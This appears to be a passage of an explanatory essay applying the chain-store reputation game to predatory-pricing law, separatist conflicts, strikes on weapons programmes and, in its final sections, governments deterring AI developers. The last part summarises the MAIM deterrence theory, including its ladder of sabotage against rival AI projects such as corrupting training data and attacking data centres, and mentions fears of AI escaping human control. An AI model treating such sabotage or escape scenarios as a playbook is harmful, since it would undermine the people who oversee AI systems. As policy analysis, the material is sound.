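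Some judges accepted the reputation argument in principle. In *Advo* (1995), a federal appeals court agreed that a firm could cut prices in a few local markets to weaken competition in others, and wrote that the theory "makes economic sense". The plaintiff lost because it hadn't shown that this was happening.

### American Airlines at Dallas

The US Department of Justice tested the reputation theory in *United States v. AMR*, a 1999 lawsuit against the parent company of American Airlines. The case concerned American's routes from its main hub, Dallas/Fort Worth, to Kansas City, Wichita, Colorado Springs and Long Beach. Small low-cost airlines such as Vanguard and Western Pacific had begun to compete on these routes in the mid-1990s.

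American matched many of the newcomers' fares, sold more seats at those fares and added capacity through extra flights or larger planes. After a newcomer left or cut back service, American generally raised fares and removed some of the added capacity. The government argued that the extra capacity made sense only as a way to drive the newcomers out. It also argued that American would recoup its losses partly on other routes from Dallas, because low-cost airlines would see what had happened and stay away.

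The setting was close to Selten's chain store. American served many routes from one hub, and small rivals tended to enter a few of them at a time. Fares and schedules were public, so other airlines could see how American had responded to entry.

The dispute over costs was mainly about which flights to count. Suppose an airline runs eight flights a day on a route at a variable cost of $7,500 each and takes in $80,000 a day. It adds four more flights at the same cost, and daily revenue rises to $100,000. Across all 12 flights, the airline still covers its variable costs of $90,000. But the four added flights bring in only $20,000 more and cost $30,000, so they lose $10,000 a day. The airline therefore passes a test that compares revenue with variable cost for the whole route, but fails if the test covers only the added flights.

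In 2001 a federal district court ruled for American Airlines without a trial. It used average variable cost as its measure of cost and found that American had priced above it. It also noted that American had mostly matched its rivals' fares instead of undercutting them. The court found no dangerous probability of recoupment and rejected the argument that American's reputation would bring in enough on other routes to make up for the low fares.

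A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2003, but only on the question of cost. It was willing in principle to consider the cost of the added capacity, but it rejected all four of the government's methods of measuring that cost. Some included costs that the extra flights hadn't caused. Another compared American's profits with the larger profits it could have made, which would treat a failure to maximize profit as a loss. Because the government had failed to prove pricing below cost, the judges didn't rule on recoupment. They acknowledged that economists had come to see predation as plausible, especially for a firm that operates in many markets.

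*AMR* therefore left open whether a reputation in other markets can satisfy the recoupment requirement. It also showed a difference between the chain-store game and the law. In the game, a firm that gives up $10,000 a day in profit by fighting instead of accommodating has a positive x, even if it still makes money on the route. Under US law, a firm can usually give up as much profit as it likes to build a reputation, as long as its prices stay above cost.

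The Department of Transportation proposed a rule for airlines that came closer to measuring x. According to Bolton and colleagues, it would have treated an airline's response to a newcomer as predatory if the revenue the airline gave up by adding capacity exceeded the most the newcomer could have taken from it, even without proof of pricing below cost. The rule would also have counted gains from deterring later entrants as recoupment. The department never put it into force, and airlines would have found it hard to follow because they can't predict demand accurately when they add flights.

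### Proving reputational predation, and the contrast with Europe

Bolton and colleagues' own proposal stays closer to existing law. A plaintiff could show that the defendant had followed a predatory strategy that economists recognise, such as building a reputation. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the market made predation feasible, that recoupment was probable and that prices were below cost. Courts could consider long-run as well as short-run costs. The defendant could then justify its prices, for example by showing that they expanded the market enough to outweigh the harm to competition.

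The chain-store model suggests that a reputation case requires a defendant who expects challengers in other markets or in later years, and that those challengers must be able to see the fight. The court should also look for evidence, perhaps in internal documents, that the defendant hoped to influence them. The number of past fights is a poor guide because, as Milgrom and Roberts found, a firm with a strong reputation rarely needs to fight.

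European Union law makes such cases easier because it doesn't require proof of recoupment. In *AKZO* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm's prices are normally abusive if below average variable cost. Prices above that level but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The Court declined to require proof of recoupment in *Tetra Pak II* (1996) and confirmed in *France Télécom* (2009) that it is unnecessary.

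*AKZO* also involved a fight in one market to protect another. A small British firm that sold chemicals for treating flour had begun supplying the plastics industry, which mattered much more to AKZO. AKZO threatened to cut its prices for flour chemicals unless the firm withdrew from plastics, and it later cut them. The Court could condemn this conduct without deciding how much AKZO would gain from it.

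Some American critics want to move closer to the European approach. An article in Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022) considers dropping either the cost requirement or the recoupment requirement, and favors dropping recoupment because it is harder to prove. Firms can tell more easily whether they are selling below cost than whether a price cut will lead to lasting monopoly power, so dropping recoupment would be less likely to discourage legitimate price cuts than dropping the cost requirement. But this reform wouldn't have changed the outcome of the government's case against American Airlines, which failed to meet the cost requirement. Under the *AKZO* rule, fares between average variable cost and average total cost could still have been illegal if the government had proved a plan to eliminate the newcomers.

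## States that face a series of challengers: separatists and weapons programmes

Kreps and Wilson suggested that their argument about firms might also apply to diplomacy. A government can face the chain store's problem at home when several regions might want independence, or abroad when several rivals might want territory or nuclear weapons. Civil wars are better documented than price wars, so political scientists have tested the model on hundreds of cases. But the results are hard to interpret because a government that fights usually wants something besides a reputation.

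### Governments and separatists

In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) treated a government as the defender and its ethnic groups as the challengers. A group challenges by demanding self-rule, and the government accommodates by granting some of it. The comparison with a chain store holds only if other groups can make similar demands later, see how the government treated the first group, and are unsure how determined the government is. Under these conditions, even a government that would rather compromise has a reason to refuse the first demand.

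Walter therefore expected governments with more potential challengers to concede less, and she tested this on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She ranked each movement by the most it ever obtained: nothing, minor reforms, autonomy or independence. She used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of future challengers. Movements in countries with more groups obtained less. She estimated that five more ethnic groups would reduce a 50 percent chance of winning autonomy or independence to about 31 percent. Governments also conceded less when potential challengers held strategically valuable land.

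Refusal also seemed to deter later challenges, since governments that had refused one challenge were less likely to face a second or third. Walter's companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006), argues that groups consider a government's earlier concessions when they decide whether to challenge it.

Three years later, Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* added case histories and laboratory experiments on undergraduates, similar to the one she ran with Tingley. She argued that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from trying to secede, not to keep the two territories for their own sake.

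Some cases fit this account badly. *Drifting between accommodation and repression* finds that the account can't fully explain how Indonesia's government treated Aceh and Papua after the country became a democracy. The government alternated between concessions and force, which is a poor way to build a reputation for either. *Peaceful and Violent Separatism in North America, Europe, and the Middle East* raises the case of Israel, which has no later separatists to deter because no group except the Palestinians would demand a state on land it controls. Yet its conflict with the Palestinians has been violent for decades.

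### The dispute over Walter's evidence

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, found serious errors in Walter's data. Her main test covered 86 movements in 51 countries, while they counted about 450 movements in the same period. Her sample had too many violent movements and too few from rich democracies. She had also missed many concessions. India gave the Nagas and the Tripuris their own states, and the Eritreans gained independence, but Walter recorded all three groups as having received nothing.

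Sambanis and colleagues recoded the concessions for the 51 movements that appeared in both datasets, once with a broad definition and once with a stricter one, closer to what Walter may have had in mind. They then reran her statistical model with their codings and changed nothing else.

| Coding of concessions | Shared movements that received nothing | Estimated effect of one more ethnic group |
|---|---|---|
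| Walter | 59% | −0.10 |
| Sambanis and colleagues, broad | 4% | −0.04, not statistically significant |
| Sambanis and colleagues, strict | 16% | −0.01, not statistically significant |

A negative number in the last column means that governments with more ethnic groups concede less. Even with Walter's coding, the effect falls by half and is no longer significant without India, which is the most diverse country in her sample and accounts for almost a tenth of the cases. When Sambanis and colleagues used a random sample of movements from their own data, the effect became slightly positive.

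This is strong evidence against a simple link between the number of ethnic groups and a government's refusal to concede, but Sambanis and colleagues accept that it is weaker evidence against the idea that reputation matters. Most ethnic groups may never want self-rule, and a concession to one may be a poor guide to how the government would treat another. For example, independence for Puerto Rico, a US territory, wouldn't necessarily set a precedent for Texas, a state.

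Nilsson (2010), in *Turning Weakness into Strength*, studied governments and rebel groups in all internal armed conflicts between 1989 and 2003. Weak rebels were more likely to reach a settlement when more parties were fighting, whereas a government that cared mainly about deterring its other opponents should have been less willing to settle. But Nilsson counted parties already at war, not groups still deciding whether to rebel. A government fighting several wars may settle one to free its army for the others.

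Forsberg's *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall* (2013) examined whether concessions invite new challenges. It looked at territorial concessions around the world between 1989 and 2004 and found no sign that they led other groups to take up arms, in the same country or across its borders.

Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* (2018) offered a way to reconcile Forsberg's result with Walter's. They argued that a concession encourages rebellion only if the government made it after fighting, because only such a concession shows that rebellion works. They also expected only groups with a grievance to respond. Their data covered 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013, including many that had never rebelled.

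The results mostly supported them. When a government grants autonomy to one group after a war, another group with neither autonomy nor a share in the central government becomes over 2.5 percentage points more likely to start a war over territory in the following year. Groups that already had autonomy or a share in power showed no such effect. The increase fades to almost nothing within ten years, partly because Bormann and Savun's model assumes that a concession's influence halves every three years.

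They found no increase in rebellion after concessions made without any fighting, but the estimate is too imprecise to prove that such concessions are safe. The effect of autonomy concessions came mostly from the years before 1990, which helps explain why Forsberg, whose data start in 1989, found no effect.

India is an example of how a government's choice of whom to reward might matter. In the 1950s Nehru's government redrew state boundaries for language groups, but dealt only with moderates who rejected violence. More groups demanded autonomy, but organized armed conflict did not spread. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists to weaken her rivals, and violent movements multiplied in the northeast. In 1989 a rebel leader of the Bodo people said that the government "agrees to negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

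In the Kreps and Wilson model, any accommodation would destroy a reputation for fighting. The evidence on separatists suggests, more narrowly, that a government can develop a reputation for giving in to violence. The evidence that fighting deters challengers is weaker than the evidence that conceding while under attack invites them. Bormann and Savun's estimates suggest that a government victory discourages other groups, but the effect is rarely statistically significant. Governments that won a war and then granted autonomy anyway were especially likely to face new rebellions, having shown that even defeated rebels could gain from fighting.

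### A dominant state and its allies

In *Reputation and Hegemonic Stability*, Alt, Calvert and Humes (1988) applied reputation to relations between states well before Walter did. The theory of hegemonic stability holds that one dominant state sustains cooperation among the others. The dominant state is benevolent in some versions of the theory and coercive in others. Alt and colleagues argued that a single model could cover both, in which the smaller states are unsure how readily the dominant one would punish them.

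Alt and colleagues used the example of the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, in which Saudi Arabia was the dominant producer. In their model, Saudi Arabia's cost of punishing other members changes from one period to the next, and only Saudi Arabia knows the current cost, so the others can't predict exactly when it will act. Alt and colleagues interpreted the collapse of oil prices in 1985–86 as a punishment that reinforced Saudi Arabia's reputation as a low-cost producer. Like a chain store's price war, the collapse hurt the defender as well as its challengers. But Saudi Arabia needed the other members' cooperation, so a dominant state may have more reason than a chain store to hold back.

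### When conceding preserves the means to fight

In all these models, a defender can fight the twentieth challenger as easily as the first. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) drops this assumption. Fighting depletes armies and treasuries, so a state that uses up its strength to prove its resolve may invite the next attack.

Treisman's model has one defender and two challengers. Each challenger can hand over whatever is at stake or refuse, and the defender can then fight or concede. A tough defender takes the stakes if it fights, while a normal one gets nothing. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by a fixed amount, and a tough defender that has already fought once wins less from a second fight.

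Suppose a fight reduces each side's payoff by 1, the stakes are 1.5 in each dispute, and one fight halves what a tough defender can win from the next. The challengers think the defender is tough with probability 0.75.

If a tough defender fights the first challenger, it gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A second fight would bring it 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so it would concede. The second challenger knows this and refuses to hand over anything.

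If the defender concedes to the first challenger instead, it keeps its strength. A tough defender would then gain 0.5 by fighting the second challenger, so its threat to fight is credible. The second challenger does better to hand over 1.5 than to refuse, because refusing carries a 75 percent chance of losing 2.5, an average loss of 1.875.

| Reply to the first challenger | Tough defender's total | Normal defender's total |
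|---|---|---|
| Fights | 0.5 | −1 |
| Concedes | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both types of defender, even the tough one, concede to the first challenger, so the second challenger learns nothing from the concession and the defender's reputation stays at 0.75.

More generally, suppose one fight divides what a tough defender can win from the next by α, which is 2 in the example. Treisman showed that if α is greater than 2μ, there is no equilibrium in which both types are certain to fight the first challenger to deter the second. Since μ can't exceed 1, there is never such an equilibrium when one fight cuts the winnings from the next by more than half.

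In the model, even a tough state may do better to give way now than to fight to prove its toughness if it expects a very aggressive challenger later. That challenger is hard to deter unless the state is at full strength, and fighting now would use up some of that strength.

Conceding deters the second challenger only if the defender's initial reputation is at least one half, so the argument does not apply to a defender that relies on a small doubt in challengers' minds. Treisman thinks states normally start with a high reputation, because everyone expects a state to respond if another invades it. The model also has only two challengers and gives the defender no time to recover between them. A state that can rebuild its army in that time has much less reason to concede.

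Britain is one of two empires Treisman used to illustrate the model. Between 1895 and 1902 it gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, a Central American canal and Alaska's border. At the height of the Boer War it had 300,000 troops in South Africa, and it worried more about France and Russia than about the United States. If its retreat over Venezuela had ruined its reputation, France should have been bolder when the two countries' forces met at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898. But the Royal Navy mobilized and France backed down.

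Spain took the opposite course after 1618. Its ministers argued that losing any one possession would lead to the loss of the rest, and went to war on several fronts to protect the monarchy's reputation. A campaign over the succession in Mantua, in Italy, diverted money from the war against the Dutch. Funding for Spain's forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and took part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Spain couldn't deter revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

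Treisman offered these cases as illustrations, not as a test. Spain probably convinced its enemies that it was willing to fight. They attacked because it could no longer fight them all, so its troubles are better evidence about capability than about reputation. Britain's stronger navy is a similarly simple explanation for the French retreat at Fashoda.

### Whether states earn reputations at all

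Some political scientists think explanations of this kind are usually enough. Treisman notes that researchers had found only sketchy evidence that other states think a state lacks resolve when it declines to fight.

Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that people explain behaviour differently depending on whether they like it. When an adversary stands firm, which is unwelcome, they attribute this to its character, but when it backs down, they think circumstances forced it to. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but rarely one for weakness. The reverse is true of allies, because an ally's retreat is unwelcome. Mercer's evidence came from what leaders concluded about one another in a series of European crises before the First World War. If he was right, backing down does little harm to a state's reputation among its enemies, so the state has less reason to fight than the chain-store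 model implies.

Daryl Press concluded more broadly in 2005 that leaders in a crisis seemed to judge threats far more by the other side's present power and interests than by its past conduct. His cases included German views of Britain and France before the Second World War and Western views of the Soviet Union over Berlin and Cuba. The Soviet Union set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet as its nuclear forces grew, Western leaders did not start to dismiss its threats.

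Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 with a statistical study of which states ended up in crises, rather than of what leaders said during them. States that had backed down in earlier military disputes faced more new challenges than states that had stood firm.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem. A state with a formidable reputation gets into fewer crises, so a study of crises misses the cases in which its reputation deterred challengers. By the time a crisis starts, the challenger has already considered the defender's record and decided to go ahead, so its leaders have good reason to talk about troops and ships. On the other hand, a state that backs down may attract challenges because it is weak. Researchers can control for military strength, but not for everything a rival's spies might know. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether challengers enter, which matters more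 for the chain-store model, but Press could observe leaders' reasoning more directly.

### Strikes on weapons programmes

The closest match to a chain store among states may be a government that attacks one weapons programme after another. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria. In June 2025 it began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined later that month.

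Such a series differs from Selten's in several ways. First, the gaps are long. Twenty-six years separated the strikes on Iraq and Syria. A government that gives each year 95 percent of the weight of the year before would give an event 26 years away only 26 percent of the weight of one today. If challengers kept arriving every 26 years and one strike deterred all later ones, deterring them would be worth only about a third of v. Reputation alone could justify a strike only if the government lost little by striking.

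Israel probably didn't need reputation to justify the strikes, because each one damaged a programme it feared. A government that thinks a strike is worthwhile for the damage it does is closer to the tough type, so its strikes are not evidence that states fight for reputation. Israel's silence about its 2007 attack on Syria supports this reading. It did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, whereas a defender who wanted to impress an audience would have claimed it. However, silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, and the states most likely to be next could still work out who was responsible.

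Waiting is also riskier than in Selten's game, because a weapons programme can become much harder to attack over time, whereas a rival shop is no harder to fight a year after it opens. Treisman argued that if the United States gave way to a nuclear-armed North Korea, this would not suggest that it lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons. Challengers can draw the same conclusion and hurry to build weapons that would deter anyone from fighting them.

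Israel's record did not keep Syria or Iran from going ahead. Both had reason to take the threat seriously, so Syria built its reactor in secret, and Iran spread its facilities across the country and put some of them deep underground. A reputation for fighting can therefore make later fights harder, which none of the chain-store models allows for.

The first strike may even have made Iraq more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the programme using Iraqi sources and interviews with its scientists. She found that before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option without a firm commitment or a well-organized plan. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret programme to produce material for a bomb, with far more resources. It had made considerable progress by the Gulf War in 1991.

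Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 and had lost a reactor that might have helped it build one. But the chain-store game assumes that a challenger who has been fought is finished, so fighting matters only for its effect on the others. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence shows that Iraq could try again, with a stronger motive and better knowledge of what to hide. To judge whether the strike was worthwhile, one would have to subtract the harm from this renewed threat from whatever the strike gained by deterring others.

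### Sanctions and deterrence that leaves no trace

The United States has mostly fought weapons programmes with economic sanctions, which are cheaper than air strikes. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way, but Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this record leaves out most of their effect.

In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that required the government to cut off aid to states that pursued nuclear weapons, which made the threat of sanctions much more credible. A state that depended on American trade, aid or protection could now see what it would lose by starting a weapons programme. According to Miller, most such states never started one. The states that did start programmes were isolated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions had little effect on them. In a statistical study of states between 1950 and 2000, he found that dependence on the United States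 made a state less likely to start a programme once the threat was credible. He also traced how American pressure affected South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for defence.

The record of imposed sanctions can understate how well a sanctions policy works. Suppose that 100 states would like nuclear weapons and that the threat of US sanctions deters 90 of them. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions stop one. Counting only the cases with imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy stopped 91 of the 100 states. Those ten cases are also the hardest, because the threat has already deterred every state it could.

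This selection problem affects every attempt to measure a reputation for fighting. If a defender with a strong reputation fights only undeterrable challengers, as in the Milgrom and Roberts model, a study of its fights will make deterrence seem weaker than it is. But a lack of challengers doesn't prove that deterrence works. The record would look the same if the threat had deterred nobody because the 90 quiet states had never wanted nuclear weapons.

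To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know who might have entered and what changed their incentives. Miller could compare states that depended on the United States with states that did not, before and after the threat became credible. Bormann and Savun could include ethnic groups that had never rebelled. A list of separatist movements is less suitable because it omits groups that the government scared off before they organized.

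The success of sanctions may also owe more to commitment than to reputation. Other states could see from the laws of the 1970s how the United States would respond, even before it had punished many of them. But the commitment was incomplete. In 1981 Congress let aid to Pakistan resume despite its nuclear programme, because the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Treisman's model suggests why this exception need not have ruined the threat elsewhere. If other states thought that even a determined government would have made it, they learned little about how the United States would treat them.

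## Whether a state could build a reputation for fighting AI developers

Governments now face another series of challengers, the companies and laboratories that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A government that lets one developer release a forbidden system shows the others that they may get away with it too. If it punishes that developer heavily, some of the others may hold back. Whether this works depends mostly on how much the government can take from a developer and how many more developers it will face later.

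### The players and their moves

A developer enters when it trains or releases a system that the state forbids, or insists on terms that the state rejects. The state accommodates by letting this pass. It fights by penalizing the developer at some loss to itself, such as legal costs or the loss of a technology its agencies wanted to use.

| Challenger | How it enters | How the state can fight | What limits the fight |
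|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic company | Trains or releases a system without permission | Fines, refusal of a licence, loss of government contracts | Courts can overturn the penalty |
| A foreign laboratory | Offers its service in the country, or trains a threatening system abroad | A ban on the service, trade sanctions, sabotage | It may have few assets within the state's reach |
| A publisher of open-weight models | Puts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, online for anyone to download | Penalties for the publisher, orders to websites that host the files | Copies stay in circulation |

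A normal government would let the release pass if no other developer were watching, but a tough one would fight anyway, perhaps because its ministers hate being defied or its voters like to see technology companies punished.

Let k be what a developer gains from an unopposed release, and P the total loss that a fight inflicts on it. If the state fights, the developer ends up with k − P. The chance of a fight at which entry breaks even is then

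b = k/P.

Suppose a release is worth €900 million. Then b, the value of the release divided by the penalty, is 0.9 if the penalty is €1 billion and 0.5 if it is €1.8 billion. If the fine were €15 million, the amount Italy demanded from OpenAI in 2024, the developer would still gain €885 million, so it would go ahead even if it were certain to pay. Many fines that seem large in news reports also leave b above 1.

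The chain-store model fits best when the harms are limited and separate, as when a series of consumer apps mishandle personal data. The state then gains from each developer that complies, whatever the others do.

### When a single success would be a disaster

Some people fear that a future AI system could give one country lasting military dominance or escape human control. A government that believed this about a particular project would gain by stopping it even if no other developer came along. In the model, that government is "tough", and its threat is credible in a single encounter. Reputation matters only if developers doubt that the government sees the project as a disaster.

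If one success ends the contest, the gains also don't accumulate with each developer deterred. A chain store that keeps out 19 of 20 challengers gets nineteen twentieths of the possible gain, but a state that wants nobody to build a certain system gains little or nothing from deterring 19 developers if the twentieth builds it. If each developer independently stays out with a probability of 95 percent, the chance that all of them stay out is 63 percent with nine developers and only 10 percent with 44. A longer series therefore makes the state more likely to fail, even though it helps a chain store.

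In such a contest, a threat to punish the developer afterwards is no more credible than a threat to fight in the last town, because the state would have nobody left to deter. The state therefore has to be able to stop the project before it succeeds.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence between states on threats of this kind. They expect a state to sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to produce superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task), because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

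Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. A state would begin by spying on an AI project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power. Missile strikes come near the top, followed by wider hostilities. They think the missiles would probably be unnecessary.

Unlike a chain store's threat to fight entrants, a state's threat to attack a rival's AI project under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't rely on a bluff. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. Common knowledge ruins deterrence in Selten's game because entrants know the store would rather share the market than fight. It helps under MAIM, provided that states really would rather attack than let the project continue.

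In the theory, each challenger also faces several defenders, since any one rival can disable a project. If four rivals decide independently and each has a 30 percent chance of attacking, the project faces a 76 percent chance of at least one attack, so no single state needs a strong reputation.

MAIM is much less suited to deterring many small developers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it works only if potentially destabilizing AI stays in the hands of "rational actors", and they don't expect it to deter terrorists or small pariah states. Against these actors, they propose nonproliferation, which reduces the number of challengers through measures such as tracking advanced chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights from theft.

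The attacks on the ladder that carry the fewest consequences for the attacker would also do the least to build its reputation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble. Training a large model is unpredictable, so the victim may put a poor result down to bad luck. But if even the victim thinks the result was an accident, other developers won't learn that the state is willing to fight. To build a reputation with them, the state would have to attack more openly and accept more of the consequences.

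*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race to build AI with general human-level abilities, argues that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of a missile attack, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. In the model, x would rise sharply, and a rival might doubt that any government would start a war over a data centre.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could still attack it during construction or recruit insiders. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres. These are good arguments against trying to hide from missiles, but they don't fully answer the objection. A data centre above ground with excellent computer security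 would still be vulnerable, though perhaps only to the kind of attack that a government is least likely to order.

### How many developers deterrence needs

Most of what governments now demand of developers is less dramatic, so a state's threats may depend on its reputation. Suppose developers think there is a 1 percent chance that the state is tough. If b is 0.5, a developer stays out under the Kreps and Wilson thresholds only if at least seven encounters remain, including its own. If b is 0.9, at least 44 must remain.

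The next table turns this around. It gives the smallest prior that would keep out the first developer in a series.

| Encounters in the series | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 13% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 44 | Almost zero | 0.005% | 0.97% |

Nine is a rough count of the American companies that matter. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to run advanced AI on its classified networks, and Anthropic, which it left out, makes nine. Breaking Defense (2026) lists the eight as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle. Some of these are better known for chips or data centres than for their own models, so nine may be too many. If the companies initially saw a 1 percent chance that the state was tough, and b was 0.5, the first three of nine would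 stay out. With b at 0.9, all nine would enter unless they initially put that chance at about two in five.

The series may be longer than the number of companies, because each company releases new models. Nine companies with five releases each would produce 45 encounters, just enough to deter the first two at b = 0.9. But a developer that returns five times also has a reputation to protect, and the thresholds no longer apply if the state isn't sure it can deter that developer.

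Technical progress is also adding challengers. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. If small companies can develop a capability that once required a giant company, many more developers can enter.

A longer series makes the first developer easier to deter only if the state can deter the newcomers too. A small team may have so little for a court to seize that P is less than k, and a foreign or anonymous one may be beyond the court's reach. If nine developers that no penalty could deter joined nine deterrable ones, the undeterrable share q would be one half. A state that fought all of them could not then justify a fight costing more than v, however patient it was.

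The state could leave the newcomers alone and fight only the companies it can reach, much as the sugar trust tolerated small refiners. Open-weight models make this less rewarding because the best of them tend to catch up with the best closed models within months, and several of the leading ones come from Chinese laboratories.

Suppose the US government persuaded an American company not to release a powerful closed model, and a Chinese laboratory published something equivalent three months later. The government would have gained three months. If it valued a full year without such a model at 12, v would be only 3. The delay might be longer in practice, because laboratories that follow the leaders can learn from what the leaders release. But v would still depend on what the undeterred developers do, which it doesn't in Selten's game.

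### What developers can infer from a fight

Developers can follow a fine or a lawsuit more easily than an official's private warning. Even when every developer sees the fight, only those who expect similar treatment learn from it. A ban on a foreign chatbot is weak evidence of how a government would treat a domestic company that supplies its army. Developers may therefore judge the state separately as a regulator of its own companies and as an opponent of foreign ones.

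This shortens each series. If 20 developers all learned from the same fights, a prior of 1.2 percent would be enough to deter the first at b = 0.8. If they were split into groups of 9 and 11 that didn't learn from each other's fights, the required priors would be 13 and 9 percent, respectively.

A reputation for fighting is also worth less to a government that may lose office. Suppose a government values each year at 95 percent of the year before and meets one challenger a year. If one fight deterred all later challengers, it could justify a loss of up to 19v. Now suppose the government has an even chance of losing office every four years, and developers would judge its successor afresh. Its effective discount factor falls to about 0.80, and the limit falls to about 4v. A president in a final term also has a known last encounter, so developers can start Selten's induction from the end of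 that term. A new government may still benefit from developers' uncertainty about how it will behave.

Leaks and careless interviews between elections reveal whether ministers really want to fight. In the model of Dilmé and Kolb, such news does more damage when b is high. A fight adds about ln(1/b) to a low reputation, which is 0.69 when b is 0.5 but only 0.11 when b is 0.9. The same bad news therefore cancels the benefit of a fight much sooner when release is very tempting.

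The contest between the state and a returning developer is harder still for the state. In the war of attrition that Kreps and Wilson analysed, a state with a reputation of 1 percent and *a* = 2 is evenly matched with a developer that has a 10 percent chance of being undeterrable if *b* = 0.5, but only a one-in-a-billion chance if *b* = 0.9. These figures assume short and frequent encounters, which is generous to both sides. They suggest that a developer with much to gain and little to lose could outlast almost any state that wasn't already known to be tough.

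### Italy against OpenAI and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was willing early on to fight AI developers. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the order on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and required a list of changes. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to keep personal data out of training.

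The later fine went much worse for the Garante. In November 2024 it ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. Among other things, it accused the company of training its models without first identifying a legal basis and of failing to report a data breach. On 18 March 2026 a civil court in Rome annulled the decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

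The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a company whose only European base is in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante opened its case. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

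*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, disputes this reasoning and warns that the Irish regulator may have no power over conduct that ended before the Irish subsidiary existed, so perhaps nobody could punish it. Any foreign developer facing a fine could then escape it by opening a European office while the case was pending. If the commentary is right, the expected penalty P for such conduct is close to zero, however determined the Garante is.

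Other European regulators did little to make the threat more convincing. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, an official from one of these authorities announced soon after the Italian fine that its decision was ready and about to be published. Developers who heard such announcements had good reason to doubt later ones.

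The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best test of whether the action against ChatGPT deterred anyone else. On 28 January 2025, almost two years after the ChatGPT ban, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It had removed its app from Italian app stores, and it denied that EU law applied to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante had found that the website still worked, that the privacy policy was inadequate and only in English, and that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU.

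DeepSeek's entry into Italy is evidence against deterrence, because some of these faults resembled those for which the Garante had pursued OpenAI. Its quick removal of the app is weaker evidence for deterrence, since the Garante had only requested information. DeepSeek may have withdrawn because of what had happened to ChatGPT, or because Italy was too small a market to argue over.

The ban was also incomplete. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website remained available. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and an order about its own service can't remove copies that other people run. The Cross-Border Data Forum article nevertheless describes the service as effectively shut out of Italy. DeepSeek probably lost many potential users there, but a developer watching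 from abroad could see that the penalty was mild.

The Garante has kept fighting since its defeat in court. In July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over its privacy information and its protection of minors. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, puts the fine at €158,000, about a hundredth of the annulled one. The company had also been late to assess the risks to personal data and to appoint an EU representative, so the earlier cases hadn't made it comply on time.

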